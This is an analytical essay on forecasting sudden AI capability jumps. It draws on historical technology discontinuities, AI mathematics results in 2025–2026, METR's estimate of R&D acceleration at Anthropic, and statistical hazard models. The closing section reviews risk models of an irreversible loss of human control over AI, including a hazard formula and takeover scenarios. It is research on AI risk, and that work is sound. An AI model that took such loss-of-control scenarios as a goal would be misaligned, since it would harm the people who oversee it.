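The most direct test of OpenAI's proposed measure is *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026). Ivanov measured the loss of the base model behind each of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text newer than the models' training data. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date.

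The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. That is about half the overall improvement of the best open models, which was 13.3 points a year. A forecast of a model's score two years ahead, based only on its loss and today's relationship between loss and score, would be about 14 points too low.

Ivanov got similar results with web text, code and a mixture of other sources, which suggests that measuring loss on code isn't a serious problem for models like these. Results on individual collections of text agreed less closely. The findings also may not apply to the leading companies, which use far more compute and don't publish their methods.

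The good fit doesn't show that the formula can forecast, because Ivanov measured its accuracy on the same 19 models he fitted it to. A straight line also can't predict a jump, because it gives the same improvement for each equal drop in loss. Large errors in the formula's predictions for new models might help identify a jump, but only after those models existed.

Other prediction methods compare many families of models at once. Snell and colleagues mention observational scaling laws, which improve predictions by using correlations between different models' results. If models that are good at one set of tasks are usually good at another, a forecaster can use the first set to predict performance on the second without training new models. But the correlations come from abilities that some existing models already have. They may not hold for a new training method, just as the correlation between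 loss and ability did not hold when reasoning models arrived.

Small experiments also have limits, since only 39% of the tasks in the study described earlier followed a simple relationship between loss and performance. A developer could check a proxy by hiding the results of its newest models, forecasting them from the older ones, and repeating this for every generation it has trained. The check should include tasks on which scores stayed at chance, since otherwise the developer will again learn nothing about false alarms.

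### Abilities outside the tests

All these methods require someone to name the ability first. A forecaster can't count rare successes on a problem that nobody has set, or collect finetuning examples for a skill that nobody has thought of. Loss is a partial exception because it reflects everything a model learns about predicting text, but for the same reason, a forecaster can't tell from it which new ability is coming.

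Tools and other software can also create a jump without changing the model's weights or loss. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of attempts. If it gets 100 attempts at each problem and a program checks its answers, it will solve 87% of those problems, assuming the attempts are independent. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

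Counting rare successes could give some warning of this kind of jump, because a forecaster who knows the 2% success rate can calculate the effect of more attempts. It might also help predict gains from reinforcement learning, which needs at least an occasional success to reward. Training can build on one success in 1,000 attempts, but may have nothing to build on if the model never succeeds. But the success rate alone doesn't show how much further training will raise it.

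Tests of complete systems measure the combined gains from the base model, its later training and its tools. Huxiu reports that on tasks expected to take a human researcher two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That share is closer to what people want to know than pretraining loss is, but a forecaster who extends the trend has to assume that the base model, training and tools together will keep improving at the same rate, and that nobody will introduce a new method like the one that produced reasoning models.

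## Past technology jumps and the record of AI forecasts

A forecaster with no precursor to watch can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for such a rate in the history of technology.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it came:

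D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

Here r is the earlier rate of progress, y₀ and t₀ are the level and date of the last record, and y₁ and t₁ are those of the new one. In the study's example, a record that had been rising by two a year stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was 100 years or more, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

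*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them, all caused by ten events. The events range from the building of an Egyptian pyramid in about 2650 BC to the discovery of a superconductor in 1987. Nuclear weapons are among the clearest examples. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and in 1945 nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times. Two of the case studies covered AI, one on chess programs and one on the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, and neither found a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

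AI Impacts found jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32%, but it chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. If 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and researchers who mostly hear about dramatic inventions pick 38 trends that include 12 of those 20, they will find jumps in 32% of their sample when the true share is 2%. AI Impacts therefore calls its figure a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. The true share could still be higher, because AI Impacts studied some trends over fairly short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

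The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had followed a curve that kept getting steeper. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

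Other jumps occur because progress counts towards a record only once it passes a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none of that progress counted until one could fly the whole distance. Scoring a ten-step problem only when every step is right has the same effect.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. A benchmark score that rises ten points a year can't jump by more than ten years' worth of progress, because the scale ends at 100. So the lack of a ten-year jump in AI would not rule out abrupt progress.

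To avoid AI Impacts' selection problem, one forecaster took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, the forecaster judged that 12 (24%) had gone through a big jump, and guessed that a third of those, or four in 50 (8%), would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

The guess of a third could be checked against the technologies that both projects had studied. The forecaster had marked seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. That is closer to a half than a third, but seven cases are too few to tell the difference. A researcher from AI Impacts raised the more serious problem that some items on the list, such as robotics, cover dozens of separate trends, while others, such as condoms, cover very few. A broad field has more chances to produce a jump somewhere, and AI is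 very broad, so a jump in at least one of its abilities is much more likely than a jump in any particular one.

The yearly rate is even less certain than the share. Among the technologies that did jump, the average wait from first mention to first big jump was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. When the forecaster left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's invention if that came later, the average wait fell to 88 years and the rate rose to about 1% a year.

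Another critic thought the exercise was nearly useless, because almost anything can look gradual with enough hindsight. European ships improved steadily for centuries, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs. The critic wanted to know whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. That is often the right question for AI policy, though the answer depends on how closely those people were watching.

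### Mathematics, July 2025 to December 2026

AI has since produced a jump that AI Impacts' method can measure. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' formula, 34 years of progress in half a year is a jump of at least 33 years, which is well short of a century but larger than any jump AI Impacts found for AI.

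The jump followed a long series of earlier steps, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* covers. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, also in Quanta, follows the questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom has collected more than 1,000 of them on a website. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes the results of late November.

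| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Several models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students |
| October 2025 | Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, uses ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about an optimisation method |
| 4 January 2026 | Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, both in their early twenties, solve Erdős problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
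| February 2026 | Models solve more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof |
| 20 May 2026 | An internal OpenAI model disproves Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture of 1946 |
| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI's unreleased model Astra produces ten more results, including solutions to three Erdős problems |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases results on 372 open problems |
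| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proves the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 |
| 23–24 November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI each prove VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI settles how fast a computer can multiply large matrices |

Some attempts failed, and these are as useful to a forecaster as the successes. On Christmas morning 2025 Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published one in 1977. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems marked as open and solved 4, or 0.6%. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353, or 2.5%.

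Someone who had extended that trend in May would have expected a success rate of about 16% by October. OpenAI's rate was 9%, on a list of probably harder problems. So a forecaster who counted rare successes, as in the method for testing small models, might have expected a large rise. But this trend has only two points, which come from different lists of problems and are easy to pick out in hindsight. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, so the rate depends heavily on which problems a company chooses. Forecasters also couldn't have learned from a rising rate that the Riemann hypothesis would be among the problems solved.

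### Whether the olympiad was a precursor

In hindsight, the olympiad seems to have been an early sign of the unit distance result ten months later and the Riemann hypothesis result 16 months later. Few mathematicians saw it as a warning at the time, because skill at olympiad problems doesn't necessarily carry over to research. The problems are puzzles with known answers that a good student can solve in a few hours.

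AI was already contributing to research mathematics two months before the olympiad. Between January and May 2025, four mathematicians tried a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. However, AlphaEvolve was searching for better numbers and constructions rather than writing long proofs.

Treating the olympiad as a precursor has the same flaw that made earthquake precursors fail, since it is a single hit with no count of false alarms. A fair test would count how often a jump in research followed when AI did very well in contests in other fields. In programming, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university contest in September 2025. Almost a year later, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, with data up to August 2026, found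 no clear acceleration in seven measures of how efficiently algorithms solve standard problems. By then, the unit distance result had already appeared in mathematics. Two fields are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but this comparison suggests it isn't zero.

The olympiad may also have helped cause the AI discoveries that followed it. Quanta Magazine reports that the contest led mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone to experiment with it, and Ryu was among those who started paying more attention. The number of AI discoveries depends partly on how many people are trying to make them, whereas people's reactions to a foreshock don't affect whether an earthquake follows.

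The small research results that began in late 2025 were a better guide than the olympiad because they were direct tests of the ability in question. But they gave less warning, because the unit distance conjecture came about four and a half months after problem 728.

### Forecasts made in advance

The olympiad is a good test of forecasters because several had estimated AI's chances three years earlier. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. In February 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance at 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

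All of them thought it unlikely, but it happened. Yudkowsky did best, giving it at least seven times the probability the superforecasters did. One event can't show whether anyone was calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But someone who previously gave equal weight to the superforecasters' view and Yudkowsky's should now favour his by seven to one, at least on this kind of question.

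Forecasts of research results were mostly vaguer. Ryu told Quanta Magazine that in a year, after two or three more model releases, there would be "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries assisted by AI". His prediction came true sooner than he expected, but he gave no probability and didn't say what would count as substantial, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. He had also seen the models work on his own problem, and he later joined OpenAI.

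In August 2026, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made a much bolder prediction. He expected AI to prove more than 1,000 conjectures a month, with the number growing each cycle, and to reach at least a million by the end of the year, with about 99% of current questions solved. Going from 1,000 in August to a total of a million by December would have required more than fivefold growth every month. With four weeks of the year left, AI had resolved about a third of the 100 most-discussed problems. Naskręcki correctly expected the acceleration but greatly overestimated its size, so choosing the most extreme forecaster would not have produced an accurate forecast.

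Many mathematicians were astonished by the October results. One result was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis that confined the nontrivial zeros to a narrower strip. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that it had seemed "complete science fiction". Reactions like this suggest that experts would have given the result a very low probability beforehand, but people who weren't surprised had less reason to write in.

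Extrapolation failed badly for the speed of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps when n is large, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best proven value of ω. METR's note on discovery gives its history:

| Year | Best proven upper limit on ω |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 |
| 2024 | 2.3713 |

The note found "no sign of acceleration", which was a fair reading of the data. Within two months, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. That improvement should have taken about 700 years at the rate of progress since 2010, but about 15 at the average rate since 1969. The size of this jump, like the Great Eastern's, therefore depends on which period is used to set the trend. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and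 Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI proved in November that ω can't be lower than 9/4, so this trend has ended.

### Capability, spending, elicitation and publication

Results can rise suddenly even when AI systems haven't suddenly become more capable. People may have spent more on running the systems, found better ways to use them (which researchers call elicitation), or published results they had been holding back. A forecaster would expect something different next depending on the cause.

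Elicitation explains some of the early Erdős results, because the ability was available before most people knew how to draw it out. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proposed solution, and repeated this until the answer held up. Until May, most new results came from hobbyists and students using models that anyone could buy, which surprised Bloom.

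More spending per problem doesn't seem to explain the October results. DeepMind's attempts in May had cost a few hundred dollars per problem. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results used $100 to $1,000 of computing. At a similar cost, OpenAI solved a larger share of problems that were probably harder, which suggests a more capable model. The partial Riemann result may have used far more computing, since OpenAI says it didn't come from its standard procedure. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model.

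Easy counterexamples account for only a minority of the results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. In djbinder's list of the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Publication made the October jump look more abrupt than it was. OpenAI chose when to publish the results and disclosed the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders can't tell how much human guidance the rest needed. However, it did say how many problems it had tried, which most announcements leave out.

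Software security shows how hard the causes are to separate. Researchers reported 9 vulnerabilities in the widely used program cURL in 2025 and 36 in less than the first six months of 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. AI found many of these, but METR's note on discovery points out that people have also spent heavily on the search, with Anthropic alone offering up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10%.

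Spending is the easiest of these causes to predict, because companies plan it and report some of it. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. That money can pay for much larger training runs. AI Impacts' record also includes jumps that followed heavy spending, such as the first nuclear weapons, which followed a project that cost about $23 billion in today's terms.

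A developer could separate the effect of capability from the effects of prompts and budget by testing two models on the same set of problems, giving last year's model this year's prompts and budget, and this year's model last year's. If the old model still fails and the new one still succeeds, the gain came from the model.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Mathematical results are visible to everyone, but AI companies' own research could speed up without outsiders noticing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed look at this from inside a company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data.

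Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

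Making 1.9 years of progress in one year is a jump of 0.9 years, which is tiny by AI Impacts' measure. The speed-up still matters because AI is now helping to build its successors, so faster progress now could make later progress faster too.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies for Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on about ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated 12. The agreement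 is encouraging, but different assumptions could easily change Cotra's figure by a factor of two.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Revised dates

The report had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

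To their credit, the forecasters count this as a serious miss, and their forecast was precise enough to be scored. It is less clear whether the event happened. If progress at Anthropic is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of what METR finds unsurprising, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.24.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Now everyone in the group expects it in 2027. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median arrival date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May pushed the date later, because a slower rise between May and November implies slower growth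 afterwards. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

A forecaster should change a forecast a lot after something with a 4% chance happens. But Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was their biggest reason for the change, and readers outside Anthropic and METR can't see most of its evidence. Their new dates could move back just as far if the estimate turns out too high.

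The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also came to expect advanced AI sooner, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. In April 2025 he had asked why language models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new discovery. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and reward a model for getting it right.

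### Slower growth inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that everyday research work is much less like that. He starts from METR's best-known measure, the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Horizons on benchmarks have grown exponentially for years. Naam compared extrapolations of that trend with data on real work at two companies, including figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

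Extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models in September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared benchmark estimates for the same models the companies were using, the gaps narrowed to 33-fold and 41-fold. The *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high for both companies. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

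The choice of an 80% success rate accounts for some of this. In October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so with a threshold just below 50%, their horizon was hours rather than minutes. Critics have also suggested to Naam that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers give an agent can't be done as described, no system will reach 80%. Others think Anthropic may be far ahead, which Naam can't test because the company hasn't published comparable data.

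Even so, his comparison shows a real miss by forecasts based on benchmarks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and such tasks are tidier than most work. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Companies' own milestones are not enough to establish whether sudden jumps in AI capability can be forecast. In autumn 2025, OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it succeeded. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate, and OpenAI judged the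 result itself. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's internal figures could soon show whether Naam or the AI Futures Project is closer to the truth. The 80% horizon would have to double nearly eight times in little more than a year to grow from 12 minutes to even one working week by the end of 2027.

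## Estimating the hazard of a capability jump

Seismologists estimate hazard by counting past earthquakes, and a forecaster could do the same with capability jumps. But AI has far fewer events to count and no agreed unit to count them over, so the estimate depends more on the forecaster's choices.

### Defining and counting jumps

An AI company has released four models a year for three years. Outside testers have scored all 12 on one index that combines many benchmarks.

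The forecaster must decide what counts as a jump before looking at the scores, because a definition chosen afterwards can produce almost any count. One option is to use AI Impacts' measure of how early a record comes, but in months instead of years. A model that comes three months after the last one and brings nine months' worth of progress is six months early.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead proposes defining a jump as capability rising at least five times as fast as its baseline rate over at least three months. That is 15 months of progress in three, so such a model would be at least 12 months early by the other measure. But if a company releases a model every six weeks, no two successive models are far enough apart to meet the three-month minimum, however fast they improve. The proposed solution is to compare each model with one at least three months older.

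In the example, five of the 12 releases were at least three months early. Two of those five were at least six months early, the forecaster's chosen threshold for a jump. None was 12 months early.

### From the count to an exceedance curve

The 12-month jumps are the easiest case because none occurred in the 12 releases. The earlier calculation for 20 releases without a jump, applied to these 12, gives an upper bound of about 22% on the probability of such a jump per release, at 95% confidence.

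Two six-month jumps in 12 releases give a rate of 0.17 per release, but with slightly different luck there could have been one or four. The forecaster can allow for this by describing the unknown rate with a Gamma distribution, whose two parameters work like a number of events and the number of releases in which they happened. A conventional starting point for someone who knows very little is Gamma(0.5, 0), which amounts to half an event in zero releases. Adding the two jumps and 12 releases gives Gamma(2.5, 12), with a mean of 2.5/12, or 0.21 jumps per release.

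After N jumps in T releases, the chance of at least one jump in the next m releases is

P = 1 − (T / (T + m))^(N + 0.5)

The chance of at least one jump in the next four releases is 1 − (12/16)^2.5, or 51%. Using the mean rate in the constant-rate formula would give 57%. The first figure is lower because it averages over all the plausible rates, and a rate below the mean lowers the chance by more than a rate equally far above the mean raises it.

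With so little data, even the choice to start with half an event changes the estimate. Starting with one full event would raise it from 51% to 58%, and starting with none would lower it to 44%.

Repeating the calculation for each size gives an exceedance curve for the next four releases:

| Months ahead of trend | Releases that far ahead | Mean rate per release | Chance of at least one in four | Chance at the ends of the 95% range for the rate |
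|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5 | 0.46 | 79% | 47% to 97% |
| 6 or more | 2 | 0.21 | 51% | 13% to 88% |
| 12 or more | 0 | 0.04 | 13% | 0.02% to 57% |

The forecaster should publish the last column too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reserves Level 5, the top of its five-level scale, for analyses that show a family of risk curves and how much confidence each deserves.

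The curve is nearly useless beyond 12 months. The record contains no 24-month jumps either, so the formula gives 13% for those and for ten-year jumps as well. Seismologists avoid this problem with the Gutenberg–Richter law, but nobody has established a similar law for AI. Two possible laws fit the counts of five and two equally well. If each doubling in size makes jumps 60% rarer, the chance of a 24-month jump in the next four releases is about 10%. If each additional three months makes them 60% rarer, the chance is about 0.3%.

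### Releases, years or compute

Next year the company plans to release eight models instead of four. If the rate per release stays at 0.21, the expected number of jumps in a year doubles from 0.83 to 1.67. But the company also plans only to double its training compute, which had been growing fivefold a year. The forecaster now gets three different answers from the same two jumps:

| Exposure | Amount in the record | Amount next year | Chance of a jump next year |
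|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 3 | 1 | 51% |
| Releases | 12 | 8 | 72% |
| Growth in compute (on a log scale) | 125-fold | 2-fold | 28% |

The right unit for the rate of jumps depends on what causes them. If they come from scale, the forecaster should use compute. If they come from new training methods, years of research may be better. If a company splits the same work into eight releases instead of four, the rate per release should fall by half.

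The best evidence would come from periods when these measures of exposure grew at different rates. If a company once doubled its pace of releases and jumps became no more frequent per year, the number of releases is probably the wrong measure. A record with only two jumps has too little data for that test.

The same choice affected a well-known estimate that Tom Davidson made for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021. He wanted the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people, by 2036. He treated each year since 1956 as a failed trial and gave the first trial a 1-in-300 chance of success. For the 15 years after 2021, following 65 failures, that gives

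15 / (299 + 65 + 15) ≈ 4%

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson also considered defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a system, or as a 1% increase in total researcher-years. If the largest amount of training compute grows fivefold in a year, that year contains about 160 compute trials. Using these definitions instead of calendar years raised his estimate by a factor of two to four. When he kept calendar years but varied the first-trial probability and starting date, his estimate ranged from 1% to 12%.

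A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch's explanation, objected that AI development has no clear "first trial", so its probability can't be used to estimate the probability of later trials. This seems a fair criticism of the 1-in-300 figure, which nobody measured. It is a weaker objection to a rate based on releases that did contain jumps, though the forecaster still has to justify treating those releases as comparable.

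Both the kind of unit and its size can affect the estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives a 33% chance of an event next year after one year without any. If the forecaster treats the same year as 12 monthly trials, the rule gives 48%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) presents a corrected version that gives 50% however finely the forecaster divides the year. The Gamma calculation also avoids the problem.

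### Adding a precursor

A hazard rate describes a typical release. If researchers find a precursor, they can use it to adjust the estimate for a particular model while it trains. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of runs with a jump in which the alarm went off first. In the example, the next release has an 18% chance of a six-month jump, or odds of 0.22 to 1. Suppose the precursor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If there is an alarm, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 80/10, which raises them to 1.8 to 1 and the chance to 64%. If there is no alarm, the forecaster multiplies the original odds by 20/90, and the chance falls to 5%.

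For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so an alarm multiplies the hazard rate by about the same factor as the odds. If the chance of a jump is 1% in each week of training, an alarm raises it to about 7.5% for that week.

The hazard rate gives a starting estimate of 18%, which precursors can then revise. A perfect precursor would move the estimate to 0% or 100%, while one whose alarms are equally common with and without a jump would leave it unchanged.

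The accuracy of the adjustment depends on how accurately the error rates were measured. Howe's hardest test could not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. At that rate, instead of 10%, the alarm in the example would raise the chance to 41% instead of 64%. Forecasters who see several precursors at once also have to consider whether they are independent. At the 10% rate, two independent alarms would raise the chance to 93%, but if the second merely repeats the first, the chance should stay at 64%.

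### Risk models for AI

AI risk models mostly estimate harm, such as damage from cyberattacks or the chance of losing control of AI systems. A capability jump is a possible cause of harm in these models, but they don't include a measured rate for such jumps.

Engineers assess nuclear plants using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into the failures it would require. They estimate the chance of each failure and combine the estimates. This works because pumps and valves have failure records. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates. They compare assessing a neural network to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

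In their version, assessors choose bands for likelihood and severity, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and record their reasons. They class capability jumps as "known unknowns" because assessors can expect jumps but have no comparable history to learn from. In one technique that doesn't need a rate, the assessor imagines one capability of a system at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. This can show which jumps would be most dangerous, but the assessor still has to judge how likely they are.

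*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to connect such judgements to test results. It starts with the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how much a given benchmark score would change each part of the risk, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, and a simulation combines their answers. The link from the measured scores to harm is still expert opinion. A forecaster with an exceedance curve for benchmark scores could use it as an input to this kind of model.

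The closest match to the worked example is Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*. They use the compound Poisson process, an insurance model that adds up the sizes of a random number of events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If N capability jumps occur over T releases, the estimated rate is N/T jumps per release, and the estimated variance of that rate is N/T². Two jumps in 12 releases give a rate of 0.17 with a standard error of 0.12. If there are no jumps, the estimated rate and variance are both zero, even though a short record without jumps doesn't show that they are impossible. A forecaster in that position needs an upper bound on the rate or a prior instead.

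Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. They base this approach on a US government exercise in which insurers price a specific scenario, a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. An analyst who ignores disasters that people have only imagined will underestimate the total rate of disasters, as Japan's planners did before the Tohoku earthquake.

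The model assumes that the rate is constant and that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. The second assumption is more worrying because nobody can check estimates for events that have never happened. If the underwriters share a bias, adding more scenarios won't remove it.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a capability from the danger of advancing to it. The event is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate is

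λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v] · e^(−S)

F is the level of capability and v is how fast it is rising. The first term, h, is the "state hazard" of operating a model at that level, which adds up while the model is in use. The second is the "step hazard" of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability is gained. S is accumulated knowledge from safety research, which reduces both hazards. Slowing down adds months of state hazard but leaves the total step hazard for the same gain unchanged, unless the extra time produces more safety knowledge.

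Because step hazard in this model is proportional to speed, one sudden leap carries the same total step hazard as ten small steps covering the same distance. It also carries less state hazard, since developers spend no time at the levels in between. A leap is more dangerous only because it leaves less time for safety research. Anyone who thinks surprise is dangerous in itself would need a different formula. If step hazard grew with the square of speed, for instance, covering the same distance twice as fast would double the total step hazard.

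Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally and that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. Under these assumptions, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.2 per month. Gan says the scenario's numbers are "not estimates". Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers that give median chances of catastrophe of 5 to 10%. A 5% chance corresponds to about a 27th of the scenario's cumulative hazard.

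*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) use the same setup and 75% figure as Gan. Their agreement with Gan adds no evidence, because all three start from one group's judgement.

| Model | Measured | Assumed or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Results of tests on the system | Bands for likelihood and severity |
| *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* | Benchmark scores | How scores change the risk |
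| Carpenter and colleagues | Past events, where there are any | Rates and losses for imagined events, and a constant rate |
| Gan | Past growth in compute | Chance of catastrophe, its timing, and the split between state and step hazard |

### What a bound depends on

Even the modest claim that a 12-month jump has at most a 22% chance per release depends on several assumptions, including that the tests would have detected any such jump. If they detect only half of such jumps, the bound doubles to 44%.

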